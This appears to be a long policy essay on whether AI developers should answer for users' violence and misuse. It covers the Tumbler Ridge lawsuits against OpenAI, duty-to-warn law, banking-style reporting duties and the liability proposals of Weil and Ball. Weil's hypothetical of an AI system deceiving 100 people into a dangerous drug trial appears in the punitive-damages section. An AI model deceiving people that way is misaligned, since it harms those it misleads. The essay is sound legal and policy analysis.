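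OpenAI wants the lawsuits moved out of California because, it argues, the witnesses and much of the evidence about what caused the attack are in British Columbia. Those witnesses include police officers, mental-health providers and school officials whom a California court can't compel to testify, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could leave some families able to recover little more than funeral costs. The choice of court therefore affects deterrence as well as convenience, since a company that expects to pay so little has little financial reason to change its threshold for calling police.

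On 3 December the federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had argued for keeping all of them sealed, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. Corley found that OpenAI's reasons were not compelling enough to outweigh the public's interest. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the press had already reported many of the messages.

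The conversations are due to become public on 8 December, except for material about making explosives and other weapons. They may help settle how alarming her messages were in June 2025, which outsiders currently have to judge from the two sides' descriptions. They won't include what OpenAI's employees said to each other about her.

Corley has not yet decided whether the lawsuits can go ahead. In its latest motion to dismiss them, filed on 18 November, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn anyone.

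### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

American courts don't generally require people to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. They make exceptions for certain relationships, and the best-known exception comes from California. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. The police questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

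In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A later state law narrowed this duty. A therapist can be liable if the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

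Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar responsibility because ChatGPT acted somewhat like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

OpenAI is right that the precedent doesn't apply directly. A therapist has professional training, meets the patient and usually treats a few dozen people at a time. But a court could extend the reasoning behind it, because in both cases somebody learns of a danger in a private conversation, the possible victims know nothing about it, and giving a warning takes very little effort. OpenAI's huge number of users is a good reason not to make it responsible for every conversation, but a weaker reason to excuse it from acting on the few that its staff have read.

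The plaintiffs may have more trouble showing that there was an identifiable victim. If Van Rootselaar named her school or a classmate in the first account, the case is much closer to Tarasoff. If she only described shootings in general, even a licensed therapist might not have had a duty to warn under the California statute. OpenAI's new policy covers users who don't mention a target, so it goes further than the statute requires of therapists.

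OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. This defence fits the claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar better than it fits the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because the latter is about what the company did not say. The cases include both kinds of claim. Corley described ChatGPT's answers to a user who said she was a minor with mental-health problems as "a central issue" in the cases.

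Even if OpenAI had a duty, the plaintiffs must show that its silence caused the deaths, which usually means showing that a report would probably have prevented them. In the arithmetic above, the police prevent only one planned attack in five, which is enough to make many referrals worthwhile but not enough to win such a case. In Tarasoff's case, the police received a warning but released the man. The families therefore need evidence about what the Canadian police would have done with this report. OpenAI will probably try to show that other people in British Columbia had better chances to intervene.

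### The Florida State University case

OpenAI is defending another lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack that killed her husband. She responds that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation.

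OpenAI can't say in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it knew nothing, because its staff had read the conversations and banned the account. The Florida dispute is partly about how much a company should notice. Even a careful system might not have flagged the gunman's questions if they looked like those of any gun owner or student, but if they pointed clearly to an attack, a court might ask why nobody at OpenAI saw them.

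In a third case, the warning came from outside the company. A woman using the name Doe alleges that she reported an abusive ChatGPT user to OpenAI, which called her notice "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing to restrict his account. He was later arrested on felony charges that included communicating bomb threats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If her account is accurate, someone in danger had already identified this man to OpenAI, so the company didn't have to find him among a billion others.

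### What the law requires companies to report

Van Dort, who reviewed the rules in early 2026, concluded that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not calling the police, and would have broken no American law if the attack had happened in the United States. Both countries allow companies to give the authorities personal information in an emergency, but neither required OpenAI to report a threat of violence. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act gives companies this permission. Corley has since found that OpenAI failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT. If it doesn't, the act neither stops an AI company from reporting a user to the authorities nor protects users' conversations.

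The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring online platforms to inform the authorities promptly when they come across information suggesting a serious threat to someone's life or safety.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Van Dort proposes a reporting duty modelled on American child-protection law. Under that law, an online company that learns of child sexual abuse material must report it to a national tipline or face fines of up to $850,000 for the largest companies. In Van Dort's proposal, a similar tipline for threats of violence would send each report to independent experts, who would decide whether to involve the police.

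This would take the final decision away from people whose employer has a reputation to protect. It would also spare the police most of the false alerts. But the experts would find it as hard as OpenAI's reviewers did to judge a stranger from text, and they might need days to decide. Van Dort accepts that the law might not have resolved a case as unclear as this one.

### Whether liability would lead companies to look less

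Child-protection law requires companies to report what they find, but not to search for it. Such a rule can give companies a reason not to look, and so can a court ruling that makes them liable only for dangers their staff have seen.

In the example with the strict threshold, the company's reviewers correctly refer 864 people who are planning violence and wrongly decide against referring another 216. Suppose that one planner in 100 carries out an attack unless the police intervene, and that the company must pay $50 million for each attack by someone it had reviewed and failed to refer. It would owe about $108 million on average, although its referrals would have prevented one or two attacks. A competitor that reviewed no one would owe nothing, even though it would have prevented no attacks.

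A company that responded to this incentive could set its classifiers to flag fewer conversations or employ fewer reviewers. It could also discourage staff from writing down that they want to call the police, because such notes would be strong evidence for a plaintiff. The stricter law might then make an attack more likely.

A company might instead report almost everybody. If its duty to report carries penalties only for missed threats, a wrong referral harms the innocent user and wastes police time but has little consequence for the company.

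Many companies might well keep looking. Online companies make millions of reports of child abuse material every year, although no American law obliges them to search for it. They have their reputations to consider, and many of their employees want to prevent the abuse. But software can recognise a known image of abuse with very few mistakes, whereas a conversation about a shooting may need a long and uncertain review. Companies might put less voluntary effort into searches that produce so many doubtful cases.

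*Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states with different laws on therapists' duty to warn and estimated that a mandatory duty increased homicides by about 5%. Violent patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists, or therapists may have avoided treating them. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many other ways that affect murder rates. An AI company can't turn away dangerous users as easily as a therapist can, but users might still stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them.

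Courts or legislators could weaken companies' incentive to avoid looking for threats by basing liability on what a reasonably careful company would have noticed, as *Tarasoff* did for therapists. A company that never looked would then be liable for attacks that ordinary monitoring would have revealed. A company that monitored sensibly, had qualified people review the serious cases and recorded its reasons would not be liable if one of those decisions turned out to be wrong. To decide how much monitoring is reasonable, judges would need to know how many threats companies find, how many they refer to the police, and what the police discover when they follow up.

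## Customer checks and suspicious-activity reports in banking

Banks already have the kind of reporting duty that OpenAI's critics want for AI companies. For decades governments have required banks to check customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, mainly to catch money laundering (disguising the criminal origin of money). Their experience suggests what benefits and drawbacks a similar duty might have for AI.

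### What a bank must do

Suppose the extortionist wants to put his ransom money into an American bank. The bank must verify his identity when he opens an account. If he applies in a company's name, the bank generally must also find out who owns the company. Identifying owners may get harder, because in August 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Sanneh's *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (2026) reports that FinCEN is also preparing a new rule on how banks must identify clients and their owners.

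Once the account is open, software flags unusual transactions and staff investigate them. Many of the alerts are false alarms, and *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025) describes reducing them as a key challenge.

Banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, so criminals split large deposits into smaller ones. In 1996 the United States therefore added the suspicious-activity report, which relies on the bank's judgment. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, counts a transaction as suspicious if, for example, it is out of character for the customer and the bank knows no reasonable explanation for it. Banks send the reports to FinCEN, which shares them with investigators. A bank can ask a customer where his money came from, but it can't tell him that it has reported him.

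The extortionist can go to prison for laundering the money, and the bank can be fined heavily if it has poor controls or fails to report him. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank. But a bank isn't fined for reporting an innocent customer, and federal law protects it from civil liability for the report.

### What the reports achieve

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025. Much of the difference may come from continuing and amended reports, which Thomson Reuters estimates add about 20% to the official count.

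Few suspicious-activity reports lead to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. In the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 large banks said they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports in 2017. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to inquiries. If the same share held for all 19, only about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry.

The institute represents large banks, which have an interest in lighter rules. Its 4% figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search FinCEN's records without contacting the bank. They ran almost 64 million searches in fiscal year 2025.

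The work is expensive. The 19 banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on it. A later survey of 15 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute (2024) found that each report took 21 hours of work. In a June letter asking FinCEN to reduce the burden, House Republicans cited an estimate of $59 billion a year for the whole American financial sector (Orrick, 2026).

In the best-known criticism, *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimates that authorities worldwide intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud*, 2021). Pol warns that the data are too poor for the findings to be definitive, but even if criminals made only half as much, authorities would be intercepting 0.2%.

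Seizures are an incomplete measure, however, because they leave out crimes that the rules deter. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) cites estimates that launderers charge 5% to 15% of the money they handle. At 10%, the extortionist would pay $5,000 to launder $50,000, but he would lose only $50 on average to a 0.1% seizure rate. Laundering would cost something even without the banks' checks, but the rules could reduce the profits of crime by far more than the authorities seize.

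The reports also help investigators. In fiscal year 2025, about 12% of the criminal investigations opened by the US tax authority began with a report from a bank or other business. In 89%, the main suspect appeared in at least one report, but this is weaker evidence that the reports help, because two-thirds of the suspects had made large cash transactions that businesses report automatically. Nobody has measured how much crime the system prevents, so it is unknown whether the leads it produces are worth $59 billion a year.

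### Why banks report too much

Takáts's model, published in 2011, explains how a system could produce more reports but less information. A bank assesses a transfer but can't pass on everything it knows. The government mainly sees whether the bank filed a report, and uses this to decide what to investigate. If investigators later prove that an unreported transfer was money laundering, the bank pays a fine.

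Let *g* be the probability that a transfer is laundering, *i* the chance that investigators uncover laundering the bank didn't report, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of a report. The bank reports the transfer if

*g* × *i* × *F* > *c*

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and its checks correctly classify 90% of the laundering and 90% of the legitimate transfers. Then 1,080 transfers look suspicious, including 90 that are laundering. The other 8,920 look ordinary, including 10 that are laundering. Suppose also that checking a transfer costs $1, a report costs $1,000, and investigators uncover 10% of unreported laundering.

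| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $121,000 | Doesn't check transfers | 0 | |
| $121,000 to $8.9 million | Reports suspicious transfers | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| Above $8.9 million | Reports every transfer | 10,000 | 1% |

With the highest fines, investigators learn nothing from the reports, because a reported transfer is no more likely to be laundering than one picked at random. Takáts calls this "crying wolf". It is worse than having no reports, because the checks and paperwork still cost money.

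American figures from the period fit the model. Fines rose steeply, and the yearly increase in banks' reports more than doubled, from about 20,000 in 1997–2000 to 45,000 in 2001–2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports whether or not they found a transaction suspicious. But prosecutions could also have fallen because investigators had other priorities, particularly after the attacks of September 2001.

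Evidence from Italy, however, shows that pressure from the authorities can improve reporting, at least when they examine how a bank works instead of just fining it for the cases it missed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones.

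### Takáts's remedies and a duty to refer AI users

An AI company with a duty to refer dangerous users could face the same incentive. In the earlier example with the strict threshold, reviewers referred about 2,000 people and cleared 119,000. If one planner in 100 attacks and each missed attacker again costs the company $50 million, the expected penalty is about $900 per cleared user. If a referral costs $100 in staff time, the company saves money by also referring everyone its reviewers had cleared. The police would then have to sort through all 121,000 names.

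Takáts's simplest remedy is a smaller fine. In this example, the company would stop referring cleared users if the penalty were below about $5.5 million per attack. A fine that small may be hard to defend to the families of people killed in a shooting, because it is much less than the harm.

A fee for each report would allow the penalty to stay high. With a $1,000 fee, referring a cleared user would cost the company more than the $900 it saved. The company would still refer the 2,000 people who failed its review, since failing to refer one would carry an expected penalty of about $209,000. The fee would account for the harm done by needless reports, each of which makes the others less useful. Takáts suggests returning the money to the industry as a whole.

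The fee may become more important as AI makes reports cheaper to write. In the banking example, cutting the cost of a report from $1,000 to $100 would reduce the highest safe fine from $8.9 million to $890,000. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to greatly increase banks' filings, and an AI company could easily automate its referrals too.

Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates serious crimes more thoroughly, so a bank that misses one is more likely to be fined. The same reasoning applies to AI companies. After a mass shooting, the police will probably examine the attacker's accounts and are likely to discover any warning the company missed. A penalty that works for minor fraud could therefore lead companies to report far too many users as possible shooters.

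Another remedy is to give banks that report well a period in which they can't be fined. The US government is moving in a similar direction. In April, FinCEN proposed a rule, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), in which it quotes the Treasury Secretary's criticism of "zero-tolerance" supervision. Under this proposal, once a bank had properly set up its controls, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures, according to a FinCEN summary (2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July.

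Holding AI companies to a standard of reasonable care, as *Tarasoff* did for therapists, would offer similar protection. OpenAI loosened its referral threshold without a legal duty to do so, and this standard would give it less reason to refer everyone. But a company could set up a review process that looks thorough and rarely finds anyone to refer, so regulators would need to test it.

### Customers who cost too much to check

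A bank can also avoid fines by getting rid of customers. If a small charity that sends money to a war zone earns its bank $200 a year but the extra checks cost $500, the bank loses money on the account even if it is sure the charity is honest. In 2013 Barclays announced that it would close the account of Dahabshiil, a company that many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families, and Dahabshiil went to court to keep it open.

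Banks file no suspicious-activity report on most of the customers they give extra scrutiny. The 19 banks in the 2017 survey considered about 2.36 million customers high-risk. At the median bank, only about 6% of high-risk customers were the subject of a report.

Some reports record only the customer's line of business. Many American states allow the sale of cannabis, but federal law has restricted it, so banks routinely file reports on cannabis businesses. About 80% of these reports flag no suspicious activity, and another 13% record that the bank has ended the relationship, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025).

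Closing accounts has become risky for banks too. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes the Trump administration's interest in investigating "debanking", which means refusing customers banking services for reasons the administration considers improper.

AI companies could easily drop customers for the same reason. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year. If she is studying computer security and her questions trigger one $50 review a month, she costs $600 a year to monitor. Banning her would be cheaper than establishing that she is harmless. The company could instead let her pay for a one-off credential check, but this would help only if it led to fewer reviews afterwards.

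### Where the comparison breaks down

Banks and AI companies both look for rare offenders among many honest customers, and the behaviour they see usually has an innocent explanation. An AI company may have better evidence of intent, because people sometimes tell a chatbot what they are planning, while a bank mostly sees names, dates and amounts.

But a transfer between banks creates a record at each of them, and American banks must keep most such records for five years. In fiscal year 2025 FinCEN sent financial institutions law-enforcement requests about 6,883 people and organisations, and received 64,259 matches, or about nine for each. A similar search across AI companies would find much less, because many accounts have no verified name, companies may delete conversations after 30 days or never store them, and people who run a model on their own computers leave no record with any company.

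The authorities can also sometimes get money back. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to FinCEN's rapid-response programme that year. FinCEN's partners froze half of it and returned $95.5 million to victims. Nobody can take back an answer that the extortionist has already copied, so a late report is less useful in AI than in banking.

Banks also have a common legal channel for their reports. They know where to send a report, what form to use and that the customer can't win damages from them for sending it. An AI company has to work out which police force in which country might act, and privacy law may be unclear. But GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that agencies without direct access to the banks' reports may not know about them, so a shared channel doesn't guarantee that the right people see a report.

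American law also lets banks share suspicions with each other. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so, but only about 1.4% of suspicious-activity reports mention such sharing. AI companies would probably need both permission and a practical reason to exchange information.

### Extending the checks to cloud computing

Before the proposal for universities to vouch for biologists, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had also borrowed from banking. Developers often train large models on chips they rent from cloud companies. The paper proposes that the US government require these companies to verify any customer who rents more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers. The government could then order a company to cut off a dangerous customer, whereas it can't cut off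 access to chips after allowing their export.

This plan avoids one of the main difficulties of monitoring conversations, because cloud companies could carry it out without reading anyone's data. They already measure computing power to bill their customers, so they could apply a fixed threshold, like the $10,000 rule for cash. A developer might still split its work among several providers, as launderers split deposits, so Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate. They designed the plan to oversee people who build powerful models, so it would not have identified someone who misuses a finished chatbot.

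In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the training reports. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, says in an undated guide that no such customer-checking scheme exists for cloud providers or AI companies.

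## Two proposals for making AI developers liable for misuse

A government could make an AI company pay for the harm its customers do and let it work out how to prevent that harm, instead of telling it which customers to check. When the offender can't be made to pay damages, like the extortionist, the hospital bears the loss unless the law shifts it to someone else. One American proposal would make AI developers pay even when they had been careful, while another would protect them from lawsuits over misuse if they met a certified standard.

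### When a gatekeeper should pay

Kraakman's 1986 article set four conditions for making a gatekeeper liable. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter serious misconduct, and the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to prevent it. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop offenders reliably, even if they look for another supplier, and the law must be able to make the gatekeeper detect them at a reasonable cost. Lichtman and Posner made a similar argument about computer viruses in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006). They favoured liability for internet providers because virus writers were often beyond the reach of the law and the providers were well placed to detect or deter them.

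The ransom attack clearly meets the first two conditions, because fines don't deter the extortionist and the AI company loses little when a hospital it has never dealt with shuts down. Detection is cheap until people have to investigate the alarms. The condition about other suppliers is the most doubtful, because the extortionist may be able to get similar help elsewhere.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sees growing agreement among scholars that developers can reduce losses from AI more cheaply than users can. Deliberate misuse may be an exception, as Curl and Rozenshtein suggested, but the threat of damages would influence the company and would not deter an extortionist who has no money to pay them.

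### How a liable company would choose its controls

The earlier service has a million users and ten offenders, each of whom would do $1 million of harm. Suppose now that monitoring prevents 60% of the harm, and identity checks prevent half of the rest. Only 5% of users ask for risky capabilities, but all ten offenders are among them, so checking only them works as well as checking everyone. For simplicity, the company bears the whole cost of its controls, including the losses of honest users it turns away. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

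| Controls | Cost of controls | Harm left | Company's total if it pays for all the harm | Company's total if it pays for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Check everyone | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Check the 5% | 0.2 | 5 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Monitor everyone | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Monitor everyone and check the 5% | 1.7 | 2 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

A company that expects to pay for all the harm would monitor everyone and check the few who ask for risky capabilities, even if no regulator knew the figures. But if victims can prove only a tenth of their cases, the company saves money by dropping the monitoring, and the remaining harm rises from $2 million to $5 million.

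A real company wouldn't bear all the losses from turning honest users away, so heavy liability could lead it to refuse too many people, especially in fields such as virology, where a few customers create most of the risk. Banks similarly refuse customers who cost too much to check.

### What negligence law already covers

Tort law, the part of the law that lets injured people sue for compensation, already applies to AI developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a company that releases a model without testing how people might misuse it, and a criminal who then uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Under existing American law, the company may be liable for negligence if reasonable safeguards would have stopped the criminal.

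A developer's liability depends largely on whether the misuse was foreseeable. Courts increasingly excuse a defendant for someone else's crime only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen it. AI companies publish reports about how criminals use their models, so they would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI as well.

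A developer might also argue that it isn't responsible once a user has jailbroken its model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes allowing this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that a company couldn't install weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that product makers have a similar duty to design against reasonably foreseeable misuse, but American courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product.

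*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) illustrates another weakness of negligence law with a driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether a smaller car would have been enough. In an AI case, a court would probably ask whether the company had used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have released the model at all.

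Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* uses an example of two AI products to show why the choice between negligence and strict liability matters. The first product earns its developer $2,500 and the second $1,000. Each needs $100 of precautions and still causes $2,000 of harm on average. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer pays only for the precautions, so it launches both. Under strict liability, it also pays for the harm, so it launches only the first, because the second would cost $2,100 and earn $1,000. If the second product were a hacking model for unverified users, strict liability would give the developer a reason not to offer it.

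Strict liability can also make victims careless, since they expect compensation whatever they do. Sarel would therefore reduce or refuse damages for victims who failed to take sensible precautions. A hospital that kept no backups, for example, might have to bear part of its loss.

### Weil's proposal to charge for disasters that didn't happen

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes strict liability for AI developers. The law already treats some unusual and dangerous activities this way. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if your neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, he must compensate you however good the cage was. Two objections to the proposal are that courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and that they usually don't hold the maker of a dangerous object strictly liable after selling it. The second objection is weaker for a model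 that stays on the company's own servers.

Even under strict liability, a rich company couldn't pay the damages from a large enough disaster. Weil would therefore make companies pay for the risk of such disasters earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts would award the victims of that accident punitive damages, on top of compensation for their harm, based on how much worse the accident could have been.

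Let *E* be the expected harm from the disaster, and *p* the probability of a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. The company faces the full cost of the risk if the punitive award is

*A* = *E* / *p*

Suppose a company offers a model with weak biology safeguards, creating a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody will use it to cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion. The weak safeguards also create a 10% chance of a smaller incident, in which a user poisons several people and does $20 million of harm. The court can make the award only if the smaller incident happens, so the award must be $10 billion for the company to pay $1 billion on average. The company then has a reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing the risk.

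Weil's own example leaves out the division by *p*. In it, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial, and the jury concludes that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. He would award the participants $2 billion in total, or $20 million each, on top of compensation for their injuries. This would be enough only if an accident of this kind were certain to happen. If its probability were 10%, the award would have to be $20 billion.

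### Whether courts could make such an award

American law generally allows punitive damages only against defendants who acted maliciously or recklessly, which victims would struggle to prove against most AI companies. State legislatures could change that rule, but the US Constitution also limits the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The $10 billion award is 500 times the compensation. At nine times, the court could award only $180 million, and the company would expect to pay $18 million for creating a $1 billion risk.

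In an earlier, more favourable case, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the court upheld a $10 million punitive award on top of just $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm if it had succeeded. But TXO had acted in bad faith against a particular victim, whereas Weil would apply similar reasoning to a company that had merely been unlucky, and to a disaster that might have killed people unconnected to the lawsuit. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional.

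Juries would also have to estimate the risk of something that had never happened. In the biology example, lowering the estimated chance of disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would cut the right award from $10 billion to $1 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier, while a jury can learn from how the system failed. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate more reliable.

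The proposal has another difficulty that better estimates wouldn't remove. A company could prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of disaster, for instance by blocking questions about common poisons but not about viruses. If this cut the chance of a small accident from 10% to 1%, the expected award would fall from $1 billion to $100 million with no change in the risk of an outbreak. If courts instead recalculated the award by dividing by the new probability, it would rise to $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might prevent only the small accidents. He would reserve the largest awards for accidents that companies can't easily prevent without also reducing the larger risk.

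### What developers and their insurers can pay

Trout found in 2025 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets and could very probably survive a $20 billion judgment. Smaller AI companies looked much less secure, but Anthropic is no longer one of them. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), its shares were worth roughly $1.75 trillion after their first day of trading in November. That value isn't cash and would fall quickly after a disaster, but a $10 billion award would probably not bankrupt the company.

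Liability for the smaller incident would bankrupt a start-up with $500 million. If the chance of that incident is 10%, the start-up's expected loss in court is at most $50 million, whatever the jury awards, so it has little reason to spend more than that to avoid a $1 billion risk. If it can copy the capabilities of larger companies within a year, the most dangerous model on the market may belong to a developer with very little to lose.

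Weil would require developers to carry insurance, with the minimum rising as their models become more dangerous. An insurer could then demand better safeguards before covering a model, and a company that could not find affordable cover could release the model only if it had enough capital of its own. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) instead recommends the system used for nuclear power, in which only the operator is liable, regardless of fault, up to a fixed limit. The limit makes the risk easier to insure, and even without it, bankruptcy would limit what victims could collect.

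Commercial insurance can't cover the largest disasters. Trout estimates that even a company with several policies can buy no more than about $20 billion of cover. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they might not cover an attack on a power grid. Weil's plan depends on punitive damages, but many states, including California and New York, generally forbid insurers to pay them, so a start-up's policy might not cover the award.

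Insurers also need to estimate how likely a loss is and how large it could be, according to the criteria in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). They have no history of AI-assisted epidemics on which to base those estimates. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the solution is a law requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own jointly. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to care how carefully the others screened and monitored their users.

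### Proving that the model helped

A victim must show that the company's failure contributed to the harm, which is hard for a hospital that doesn't know its attacker used AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues list this difficulty among the limits of tort law.

Sarel reaches a similar conclusion by applying Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation to ChatGPT. Developers know more about their own systems than regulators do, and lawsuits tend to cost less than running a regulator. Both factors favour liability. Whether developers could pay for the harm depends on its size. The chance that they would escape a lawsuit favours regulation, unless the rules make it easier for victims to sue. Sarel mainly had in mind a lawyer who relies on a false answer from ChatGPT and who, unlike the hospital, at least knows which chatbot was involved.

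The AI company may have the evidence in its logs, but under ordinary rules it has a reason not to keep them. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts treat missing or selectively kept logs as evidence of a defective design, and require the company to prove its case if it was best placed to preserve the record. This would encourage logging even where no regulator required it. It would also make it risky for AI companies to offer zero data retention, which a bank or law firm may have good reasons to want. Courts could avoid this by accepting logs that the customer keeps, as long as they survive until the lawsuit.

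### Ball's proposal to shield certified companies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes removing much of this liability for developers that join a certification scheme. Nobody could sue them in tort over harm done by customers who misused their models. They would still be liable for their own accidents, such as a model that escaped during testing and defrauded people.

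A government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers that met them. Each developer could choose a certifier, which would audit it once a year, or stay outside the scheme and go without its protection from liability. A certified developer would lose that protection in any case where it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network. If a criminal defrauds thousands of people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. He thinks intelligence has so many uses that almost any misuse is foreseeable, so courts would find it hard to say where a developer's responsibility ends. Juries without technical knowledge would write the first real safety standards. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half of what defendants pay.

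He also expects plaintiffs to sue the richest company involved. In 2025 a Chinese start-up sold an AI agent called Manus that used models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If a business had harmed someone with it, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however small its part. Plaintiffs probably do choose whom to sue this way, but juries may be fairer to rich companies than this suggests. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research that found no support for the simple theory that juries rule against companies because they are rich.

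The telephone comparison isn't very convincing, because an AI company has a much better chance of stopping the fraudster. It runs classifiers on his requests and supplies the answers, whereas a phone company doesn't listen to his calls or write his script. Ball himself notes that many of the industries with this protection are heavily regulated, so his plan should be judged on whether certification would be strict enough to replace the lawsuits.

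Companies will be tempted to choose a lenient certifier. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every company it had certified would lose its protection. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a company $30 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $500 million. If the chance of revocation is 1% a year, the expected loss is only $5 million, so the company would still choose the lenient certifier. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $50 million, and a stricter certifier is the better choice.

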